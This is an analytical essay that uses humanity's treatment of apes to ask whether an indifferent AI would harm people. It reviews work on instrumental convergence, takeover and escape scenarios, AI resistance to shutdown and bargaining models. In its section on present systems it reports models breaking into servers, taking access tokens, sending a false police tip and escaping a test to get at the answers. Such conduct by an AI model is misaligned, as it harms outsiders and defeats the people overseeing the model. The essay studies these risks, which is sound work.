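In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to behave in certain ways unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It would play better with more computing power, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would win no games if somebody unplugged it, so it also has a reason to stop anyone who tries. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro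 (2013) points out that the goal of winning at chess includes no penalty for murder.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), all of which people also need. The argument covers a very wide range of goals, but it depends on how the system pursues them. A robot that played ten games and then stopped would have much less reason to rob a bank than one that tried to win as many games as possible. Omohundro also thought that designers could counteract such tendencies by giving AI systems cooperative goals, and that laws could help, as they do with dangerous people.

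Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument about resources into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and call an agent indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. They prove that the agent will interfere with such a region if it can get more resources out than it puts in and can use the extra to do better elsewhere.

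Their simplest example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and spends one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the region where people live, and is indifferent to that region. Suppose the region has 10 bits and the rest of the universe has 1,000 zeros. If the agent left people alone, it could burn 500 of the zeros to turn the other 500 into 1s. If it also burnt the people's 10 bits, it would need to burn only 495 zeros and could turn the other 505 into 1s. It therefore burns the people's bits, although it has a hundred times as many elsewhere.

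Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. An indifferent agent could take both the Earth and the asteroids, and it will if both are worth the trouble. The Earth would be worth something to it. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living things. Burning all of that living matter would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which is a gain, but a small one for an agent that expected to last for millions of years.

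In the model, the agent can work out the best plan available to it. Real systems can only approximate this, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a particular system might never find a way to exploit the region. Their theorem describes what an indifferent system would do once it had found a way to profit from the places where people live.

### Side effect, use and removal

An indifferent AI could harm people in the same three ways that indifferent people harm apes. The last column of the table applies the absence test to each.

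| Way of causing harm | Ape example | What an AI might do | How the AI would fare without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A logger fells an orangutan's fruit trees | Cover farmland with solar panels, or overheat the planet | The same |
| Use | A hunter shoots a gorilla for meat | Exploit people as workers, test subjects or raw material | Worse |
| Removal | A farmer shoots an orangutan that eats his crop | Kill or confine people who could switch it off | Better |

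Waste heat shows how large a side effect could become. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts from the sun, so the heat from their machines hardly affects the planet's average temperature. If an AI's factories and computers released 12,000 terawatts from fusion reactors, they would add a tenth to the heat the planet has to shed. The surface would warm by about 7°C, according to a simple calculation that leaves out changes in cloud and ice. An industry that started at today's rate of energy use and doubled every year would reach that level in a little over nine years. The AI could do this without having any view about people, as long as its machines worked well in the heat.

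An AI that needed people as workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but only until machines could do the work more cheaply. People would have no such protection from an AI that needed their bodies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a system with the goal of curing cancer that might kidnap people for experiments, much as laboratories once bought chimpanzees because their bodies resemble human ones. Yudkowsky mentions the atoms in human bodies, but those bodies contain only a tiny fraction of the matter and energy on Earth. An AI that wanted raw materials would have a much stronger reason to take people's land than to take their bodies, and people would die because they lived on that land.

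Whether an AI has a reason to remove people depends on what they can do to it. A machine that nobody could switch off would have no reason to kill people to protect itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes the power to correct an AI as one of its remedies, but an indifferent AI could treat the people who hold that power as an obstacle. A wildlife law can be a similar obstacle to a logging company, but the company can obey the law and still make money elsewhere, while the chess robot cannot win games once someone unplugs it.

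### Soares's case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares responds to the common hope that a superintelligence would leave people alone because it had no particular reason to kill them. His answer assumes an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare and is powerful enough to do as it likes.

Much of his case concerns energy. Living things can be burned for fuel, which would let the AI reach its goal a little sooner. If the AI preferred the sun's far larger supply of energy, it might surround the sun with collectors, and the Earth would freeze. Burning living things would use people as fuel, but freezing them would be a side effect, since the collectors would work equally well if the Earth were empty.

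Soares also argues that an AI might kill people to remove a threat. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if people by themselves could not. The AI could watch everyone on Earth and stop each attempt, but people would try to evade it, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier. An AI acting on this reasoning would intend people's deaths and might plan them carefully, but it need not hate anyone. It would be more like the plantation managers who paid for dead orangutans to protect their palms than like a logger who never thought about apes.

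People might be able to protect themselves from an AI that harmed them only as a side effect by moving out of its way, since it would not pursue them into places it did not need. But an AI trying to prevent a rival AI would have a reason to look for survivors anywhere they might build one. The usual picture of people as bystanders, like apes in a forest that somebody wants for timber, leaves out this possibility, which is one of the more dangerous ones.

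Soares also considers the animals that people keep. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and he says that the horses that outlived their economic usefulness survive because some people like having them around. Cows remain numerous because nobody has yet found how to turn their matter into something more useful to people. On this view, an AI that had a use for people would be safe only until it could make something better from the same materials.

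### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that the argument ignored how little an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that killing humanity would increase a superintelligence's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. An AI that spared people would lose resources mainly because it would have to develop more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, which he thought would delay it by about a month. The universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of the AI's reach, but it would lose very few of them in a month.

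Christiano argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a slight preference about people would outweigh them. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than that on many things, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. An AI's preferences might be just as varied. He also thought that bargaining and trade could give an AI a reason to spare people.

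In the bits example, abundance helps people only if the AI cares about them at least a little. With 1,000 zeros elsewhere, burning the people's 10 bits raised the agent's total from 500 to 505, a gain of 1 per cent. With a billion zeros elsewhere, the agent would still gain five, but that would be only one part in a hundred million of its total. An indifferent agent would burn the bits in both cases. An agent that valued leaving people alone as much as six extra 1s would spare them in both. If an agent's concern for people grew in proportion to its total, even a tiny concern would be enough to spare them in the larger universe.

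People spent about $50 million a year on orangutan conservation, or one two-millionth of the world's income, taking Christiano's figure of $100 for a trillionth. That is 500 times the one-billionth share at the top of his range. Orangutans still declined, probably because saving all of them would have cost far more, given how much of the lowland forest people wanted. Their decline therefore shows how slight concern can fail when the price is high, but not that it would fail if the price were a billionth of the world's income.

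The argument that few resources are at stake also works in the other direction. Christiano noted that a slight preference for people's death would outweigh the gain in resources just as easily as a slight preference for their survival. If an AI disliked people a little, killing them would use very little of its resources. In the invented forest, a weight of 2 made no difference on plots worth a profit of 100, but it determined what happened to the apes on plots worth close to nothing.

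Christiano did not think people would be safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, and he thought an AI that did not care at all and killed people for their resources was a less likely reason for it than three others:

- Several AIs might fight one another. Developing a few days faster could then win one of them a much larger share of everything, so it could not afford to slow down for people's sake.
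- A fairly weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them resisting.
- An AI might have some preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting the Earth in particular as a data centre, being impatient, or simply not liking people much.

Dislike is the only item on this list that involves hostility. In the first two cases, sparing people would be a large sacrifice for the AI at that moment, even if it was tiny compared with everything the AI might eventually own. Christiano applied the same reasoning to Soares's argument about rivals, saying that a very powerful AI could guard against people with less than a trillionth of its resources, but a weak one might find it easier to kill them.

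Soares replied that he doubted there would be long fights over resources, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. He insisted that his post was about an AI with no concern for people, and accepted that whether an AI would have any concern was a separate and necessary part of the argument. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he believed that making an AI care even a little about people, and keep caring as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right values.

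His reason is that slight concern could attach to the wrong thing. People who protect nature might also change it to suit themselves, for example by preventing animals from suffering in the wild. An AI might similarly replace people with an improved imitation that satisfied its preferences better. In the bits example, when Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the agent some concern for the people's region, it turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, whatever the inhabitants would prefer, because it cares about 1s.

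Christiano's argument about resources is the stronger one. If the resources at stake are as small as he estimates, an AI would need to be almost perfectly indifferent for resources alone to determine whether people lived. Soares is more convincing about what "caring" would require. An AI would have to care about people staying alive, as people, early enough to matter, while it might still face serious competitors. Neither offered evidence that could settle how often AI systems would develop that kind of concern. Another commenter first estimated a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent, which suggests that the available arguments only loosely constrain such estimates.

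### What present AI systems do

AI companies have begun to publish cases in which their models harmed outsiders' interests while trying to complete a task. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the report "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most of the cases Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

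In one case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error while Claude Mythos Preview was using it. The model found a flaw in the code on the university's server, ran its own commands there and completed the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to get data available only for a fee. These are minor examples of use, because each model needed the server or database.

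Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a message claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Misleading the police did not help it with its task, so the false tip was more like a side effect. The department marked the message as spam and never passed it to investigators.

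OpenAI has reported similar behaviour. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, two of its models were taking a test of their hacking ability in July 2026 when they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the models broke in only because the database held the answers. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a model that put a photograph from its task on the internet without permission so that it could run an image search, which then failed.

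Anthropic's explanation of its cases fits Russell's argument quite well. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around the limits on their tools. If a model was rewarded for finishing a task and not penalized for breaking a rule, training would have encouraged it to break the rule whenever that helped it finish.

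The cases are weaker evidence about what the models care about. Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form several times after an instruction to stop before the final step, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes more serious incidents, including attacks on real companies' systems, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this would have had no reason to think it was harming anybody. As with the shopper who has never heard where palm oil comes from, the way to find out whether the model cared would be to tell it the facts and see whether it stopped. Asking it afterwards is not enough, since Anthropic cautions that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент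 отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

It is also unclear from the published cases how common such behaviour is. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, most of which had caused no known harm in the real world. Some came from tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Nobody can calculate a rate from that total without knowing how many tasks the models completed properly.

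Tests can also mislead because models sometimes recognise them, and may then behave better or worse than they do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to compare models, because those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

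These incidents show that an AI can harm strangers while pursuing an ordinary task, without being asked to and without any sign that it wanted to. None of them involved a system gathering resources for a goal of its own over months, or killing people to prevent a rival. Soares's scenario requires an AI with lasting goals and much more power than these systems had, and a failure to correct it in time.

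Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal tests, and its new detection tools blocked all the reported actions when the company tried them. But the Philadelphia police received the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The delay did little damage because the tip was easy to dismiss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy works only while people can react faster than the system changes the world, and a much more capable system could change a great deal in 72 days.

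## Where the ape case and the AI case differ

The history of apes may be a poor guide to what an AI would do to people, for several reasons. One is that apes have never been able to inspect humans or change what humans want. Anthropic, by contrast, could at least investigate Claude's false tip and cut off the model's internet access.

### Large brains came long before guns and roads

Cantor attributed the chimpanzees' plight to humans having brains about three times as large. But people had brains that large long before they had much power over apes. The oldest known members of the human species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, lived about 300,000 years ago. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports that their brains were within today's range of sizes.

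David Chapman, a former AI researcher, emphasizes this delay in his book *Better without AI*. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years people were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture developed rather than because people became cleverer. A commenter quotes this passage under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

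The essay's author reaches a similar view by looking at other animals. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but they don't dominate leopards, which sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a place controls it, and suspects that people crossed a threshold that other animals have not. The author considers it an open question whether an AI could cross another threshold above people.

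Some of Chapman's dates need correcting. *From fossils to mind* notes that only fossils less than 35,000 years old show the same brain shape as people today, so people 100,000 years ago may not have thought exactly as we do. Culture is also older than Chapman suggests. A passage DeLong quotes in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful* describes human ancestors who hunted large game, cooked and made complex tools 750,000 years ago, and argues that these skills had already been building up over generations.

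Apes also suffered at human hands before modern technology. Orangutans once lived from southern China to Java, and people hunted them from the late ice age onwards, according to *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies*, though researchers disagree about whether hunting or a changing environment shrank their range. *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* found strong genetic support for a decline on Borneo after the first farmers arrived.

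Still, the largest quantified losses are recent. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* cites an estimate that orangutans fell from about 315,000 around 1900 to 27,000 in 1997. The second figure must be far too low, since Borneo alone seems to have lost more than 100,000 in the 16 years after 1999. But the twentieth century was clearly disastrous for orangutans. Human brains did not grow during that century, so guns, roads, chainsaws and world markets explain the timing of the losses much better than intelligence does.

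*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that this history cannot repeat itself between AI and people. In this view, people differ from chimpanzees mainly because they have symbolic language and improve on their ancestors' tools. Both abilities were entirely new, whereas an AI could only extend what people already have. Vinding adds that people can use physics, economics and game theory to understand a future AI, while chimpanzees have no theories about people.

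Vinding uses chess ratings to suggest that there may be little room above the best human minds. A beginner's rating is around 300, the highest any person has reached is 2,882, and by one estimate perfect play would rate about 3,600. The best player is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores fewer than two points in every hundred games, even if he understands every rule and most of the opponent's moves. If the two were competing for land, the weaker player would lose nearly all of it.

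An AI could also acquire power the way people did, by accumulating knowledge and tools, and it would not have to start from nothing. Commenters on the LessWrong essay point out that language models already learn from more text than anyone could read. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying an AI might take minutes. If 1,000 copies could pool what they learned, they would gain nearly three years of experience each day. One commenter doubts that this makes the models superhuman, since a model trained in 1950, without the internet, might have been able to do very little. Most people, too, could not invent Arabic numerals or make bronze without help.

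A better reason for hope is that people can use AI, while chimpanzees never had the use of human technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people owe their power to technology, and that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. This is reassuring only as long as the AI does what those people want. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database during a test, for example, the break-in did not make the people running the test more powerful.

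Greater intelligence therefore does not guarantee domination, but it could still lead to it gradually. An AI would need energy, factories and money, or influence over people who have them. Acquiring these would take time and leave traces, so people would have chances to intervene. The process would probably take far less than the 300,000 years it took humans, because the AI would inherit technology that people had to invent.

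### What the gorilla leaves out

Brock objects that the gorilla comparison never specifies which abilities would make people helpless. The word "smarter" covers several separate claims about a machine, which are then accepted without argument.

The definitions Brock compares show that speakers can mean quite different things by "intelligence" without saying which. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom means roughly how well a system finds ways to achieve an end. OpenAI's charter sets a target of highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, but doesn't define intelligence. Brock imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they don't need. It might make a fortune without learning quickly or having any plans of its own.

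Some versions of the comparison are more specific. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) attributes people's power to intelligence, learning and coordination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how an AI might avoid being switched off. It could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It could also break into critical systems to gain bargaining power.

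None of this requires the AI to be conscious, just as a bulldozer can clear a forest without having experiences. Brock rightly says that a machine's resistance to interruption would not prove that it feared death. But people trying to switch it off would face the same difficulty whether or not it felt anything.

The table replaces "intelligence" with some of the things that gave people power over apes, and suggests what an AI would need instead.

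| What gave people power over apes | What an AI might need | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Guns that kill at little risk to the hunter | Ways to take over or disable critical systems | Stronger computer security |
| Roads into remote forest | Access to networks, money and machinery | Strict limits on what each system can reach |
| Companies and traders that coordinate many people | Many copies working towards one goal | Monitoring that finds and stops unauthorised copies |
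| Knowledge passed down over generations | The human record, plus whatever the copies learn | Very little, since developers have already supplied the record |

People can try to limit the power of AI systems or shape their goals, but gorillas could do neither with humans. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends concentrating on limiting power. It distinguishes a system's capabilities from its power, and argues that people can keep very capable systems from becoming powerful by auditing them, monitoring them and giving them only the access they need. Many AI alignment researchers doubt this and concentrate on making sure that a powerful system would not aim to harm anyone.

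Brock is right that the comparison with gorillas can't establish which abilities a machine will have. The claims it leaves out may still be true, and researchers can test some of them by giving models tasks such as breaking into a secure computer or copying themselves. If AI systems turned out to lack these abilities, or if people could reliably deny them access, the comparison would be far weaker, however well the systems did in examinations.

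### Apes did not design people

People are building AI on purpose, as Taipei Times (2024) points out, whereas gorillas' ancestors gave rise to people by chance. People also wrote most of the text that AI systems learn from. An AI might therefore be much warmer toward people than people are toward apes.

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, gives an optimistic version of this argument. Its author, who works with advanced AI, expects a sufficiently capable system to recognise people as its forerunners and identify with them, partly because the two would share memories. The author also expects intelligent systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation, so one that identified with people would want to preserve them too.

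The chimpanzees in the title are an awkward example for the optimist, because people know that chimpanzees are close relatives that share about 98 per cent of human DNA. One commenter says people will still happily sacrifice the animals' welfare for other things they want. The author mentions Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent decades defending chimpanzees, but another commenter replies that intelligence was not what made her exceptional, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists.

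The author answers that people have limited attention and have to choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about far more. Limited attention may well explain why a shopper has never heard where palm oil comes from, but it doesn't explain why a company clears a forest where it knows orangutans live. Sparing them would mean giving up valuable land, even if the company could think about more things at once.

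Carlsmith warns against trusting signs of kinship in an AI. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them, until one killed him and his girlfriend. One of the men who recovered the remains thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith says that AI will wear a human costume. Developers will train AI systems to seem like people, and the systems may have reasons to seem more human than they are. They will probably understand people far better than any bear does, but even a system that understood people perfectly could give their welfare no weight.

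*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for scarce resources. Developers, by contrast, select AI for being useful to people, so it tends to become submissive and flattering. On this view, people should worry more about chatbots that encourage their delusions than about machines that want to enslave them.

This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would share the ambitions of a male chimpanzee. But usefulness can also encourage harm to outsiders. A system could break into a server to get what its user asked for without any urge to dominate anyone. Competition might also return. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI systems that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do.

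*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists principles that a conscious superintelligence might follow. Van Belle has high confidence that it would put its own needs before people's, and low confidence that it would favour people for having created it. But Van Belle thinks it might still treat people well because it would want its own successor to treat it well. Van Belle acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for the list, so the confidence ratings are one researcher's guesses.

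The difference that most weakens a direct inference from apes to AI is that developers choose what to train an AI on and what to reward, and they can test it before releasing it. How much people cared about apes is therefore very weak evidence of how much an AI will care about people. But people's safety then depends on how well developers do this work. If they did it badly and produced an indifferent AI, the ape record would again be relevant as evidence of what indifference can do.

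### What people could offer in return

A farmer and an orangutan that raids the farmer's orchard could both gain from a deal. If the orangutan agreed to stay out, the farmer could leave it a basket of fruit every week and stop guarding the trees at night. Neither can propose this to the other, so the farmer may shoot the orangutan instead.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to trade with people. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and Grace estimates that they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants, because they have no way to explain the job to them or promise payment. An AI could do both with people, and even someone with no useful skills could trade by agreeing to move out of its way.

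Thompson (2026), an economist, asks in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* how far such bargains could protect people from an AI that gives their welfare no weight. In the model, people own zinc that the AI wants for making paperclips. Thompson starts with people in a strong position, then removes their advantages one at a time.

At first, people can punish an AI for theft, but they will do so only if punishing it is less bad for them than accepting the loss. In that case, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

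Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI keeps them from leaving by taking only part of what they have.

In the next version there are no rivals and nowhere to go. The AI can steal everything this year, but people will then have less reason to produce zinc in future. Or it can take a smaller share every year, like a ruler who taxes people without ruining them. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later year, *T* the yearly tax, and *d* the value it places now on one unit of zinc next year, between 0 and 1. Over an endless future,

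- taxing is worth *T* ÷ (1 − *d*);
- stealing is worth *S* + *d* × *s* ÷ (1 − *d*).

The AI therefore taxes people if *d* × (*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, it taxes them if *d* is at least two-thirds. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan.

Finally, Thompson considers a case where the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that people haven't produced, so it may pay for some in advance. If it is too impatient to do that, it ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

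Rwanda's mountain gorillas are rather like Thompson's taxed population because they bring in income from tourists every year. A poacher in an unguarded forest has no such reason to spare a gorilla, because another hunter may shoot it tomorrow. The poacher also doesn't need the gorilla's cooperation to get its meat. Similarly, people could stop mining zinc, but an AI could still take their land and the zinc in the ground.

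The protection fails if the AI can replace people with something more profitable. Suppose that, after taking everything in the first year, it can run machines that earn 60 a year on the same land. The table adds this choice, which is not in Thompson's model.

| What the AI does | Value if *d* = 0.5 | Value if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes people every year | 80 | 400 |
| Steals everything, then takes what little people still produce | 110 | 190 |
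| Takes everything and replaces people with machines | 160 | 640 |

When machines are available, the AI replaces people however patient it is, because the machines bring in more each year than the tax. A more patient AI gains even more by replacing them. If the machines brought in only 30 a year, replacing people would be worth 370 at *d* = 0.9, less than taxing them, so the AI would keep taxing them.

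Thompson argues that people would remain useful because a superintelligence could spend its time on harder problems and leave work such as producing zinc to them. But people need land, food and energy. If machines can do the same work with fewer resources, the AI gains by replacing people, even if it has harder problems to work on. Grace also accepts that people will eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to people if people and ants could communicate.

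An AI that needed nothing from people might still harm them as a side effect, such as by polluting their air. Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to stop, and that they would have more reason to pay if the harm were greater. But they would need to have something the AI wanted. Conservationists can offer a palm oil company money, but often not enough.

Even if bargaining works, the outcome may be grim. Thompson notes that the same reasoning would lead an AI that enslaved people to give them food and medical care if this made them more productive.

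Unlike apes, people can also make threats that they cannot take back. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve can beat a more intelligent opponent who wants to live. People might similarly arrange for an AI's power supply to shut down automatically if it attacked them, although the AI might make an irreversible threat first.

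Unlike apes, humans can bargain, and this advantage should matter most in the early years, while AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. It protects people much less once AI can do those things itself.

### Whether an AI could find what it needs elsewhere

Van Belle doubts that a superintelligence would compete with people for resources. It would mainly need computers and energy, which it could get elsewhere, and in the long run probably more easily in space. Van Belle adds that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation, so an AI with so many alternatives seems unlikely to treat people as rivals.

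People's treatment of apes offers only weak support for the idea that an indifferent AI would leave people the resources they need, since most great apes live outside protected areas. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to Tipler also applies, because an AI with plenty of resources elsewhere would still take people's resources if they were worth the effort of taking.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) has a more careful version of the argument. An AI that could gradually build industry in space would have a way to escape human control without controlling the Earth, and might prefer that to a fight it could lose. Much of the debate assumes that an AI would have to control the Earth to be secure.

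As an invented example, suppose complete control of the Earth and space is worth 100 to an AI, and living under human control is worth 50. A rebellion has a 60 per cent chance of success, and if it fails, people switch the AI off, which is worth 0. Rebelling therefore has an expected value of 60, which is more than 50, so the AI rebels. If it could leave peacefully for a future worth 80, it would do that instead.

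But suppose the AI has left the Earth and is beyond people's reach. Taking the Earth too would raise its total from 80 to 100. An attack with the same 60 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 92, because the AI keeps its 80 even if the attack fails. It would stay away only if the losses from attacking exceeded 12. Leaving makes the AI less afraid of people, but it also removes a reason not to harm them.

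An AI would also need mines, factories and rockets on Earth before it could build anything in space, and its first computers would be surrounded by people. In central Africa, gorillas suffer most near unguarded roads, even though the region still has plenty of remote forest. Similarly, people living near the AI's first power stations could be harmed even if the AI could later use resources from asteroids.

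Plentiful resources in space would also not stop an AI from removing people it regarded as a threat. Van Belle makes an exception for real threats, and people who could build a rival AI might qualify. These resources therefore weaken the case for expecting a long struggle over the Earth, but they do little to make the early years safer.

### Whether "humanity" did any of this

The comparison treats humanity as a single group, which is the powerful species in the ape case and the victim in the AI case. But people differ in their influence over AI, just as they differ in what they have done to apes. Some critics think that talk of humanity and superintelligence draws attention away from the people who make the decisions.

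*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on computer-security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, applies this criticism to AI. It describes the public argument about AI as partly "a contest about control and power", including how society should distribute resources. It urges readers to look beyond each side's claims and ask what would follow if that side got its way.

O'Reilly Radar's *Strawberry Fields Forever* criticizes the fear that an AI told to grow strawberries might cover the world with them. It describes a family that lost its farm when the father was sent to an internment camp for Japanese people during the Second World War. A property investor ended up with the land, and it became a car park. The essay says that "our fears of AI are really fears of ourselves", and that solving such problems will take better people than Elon Musk and perhaps Sam Altman.

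A government interned the farm's owner and an investor profited, so nobody would say that humanity took the farm. We can also name those responsible for the ape losses. Plantation managers in East Kalimantan paid for dead orangutans, and companies built roads in central Africa without paying for guards. Most people had no say in either decision.

An AI company is more like the logging company than like the apes, because it develops new abilities for profit and strangers may be harmed as a result. A commenter on *Are We Their Chimps?* expects little better from Meta, which is spending heavily on what it calls personal superintelligence, because the company has so far put profit ahead of people's well-being. An AI company that releases a system it cannot reliably stop is like a logging company that leaves its road unguarded.

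*AI as Normal Technology* gives some reasons to think such behaviour can change. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once neglected safety because other people paid for the accidents, and regulation made the companies bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. According to the essay, though, this may not work for a company so large that its failure could bring down civilisation.

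The people whom AI companies put at risk can vote, sue and stop buying the product, whereas orangutans had to wait for people to act on their behalf. This difference seriously weakens any comparison that treats people as helpless.

Still, the criticism does more to shift the comparison to AI companies than to refute it. If a company told its AI to do something harmful, the company would be the one treating people as loggers treat apes. If the AI did something that nobody at the company wanted, as when OpenAI's models broke out of their test, the company would be responsible for building and releasing it, but we could not predict what the AI would do next from the company's motives. A regulator would then have to deal with the company's indifference to outsiders and, separately, with the AI's.
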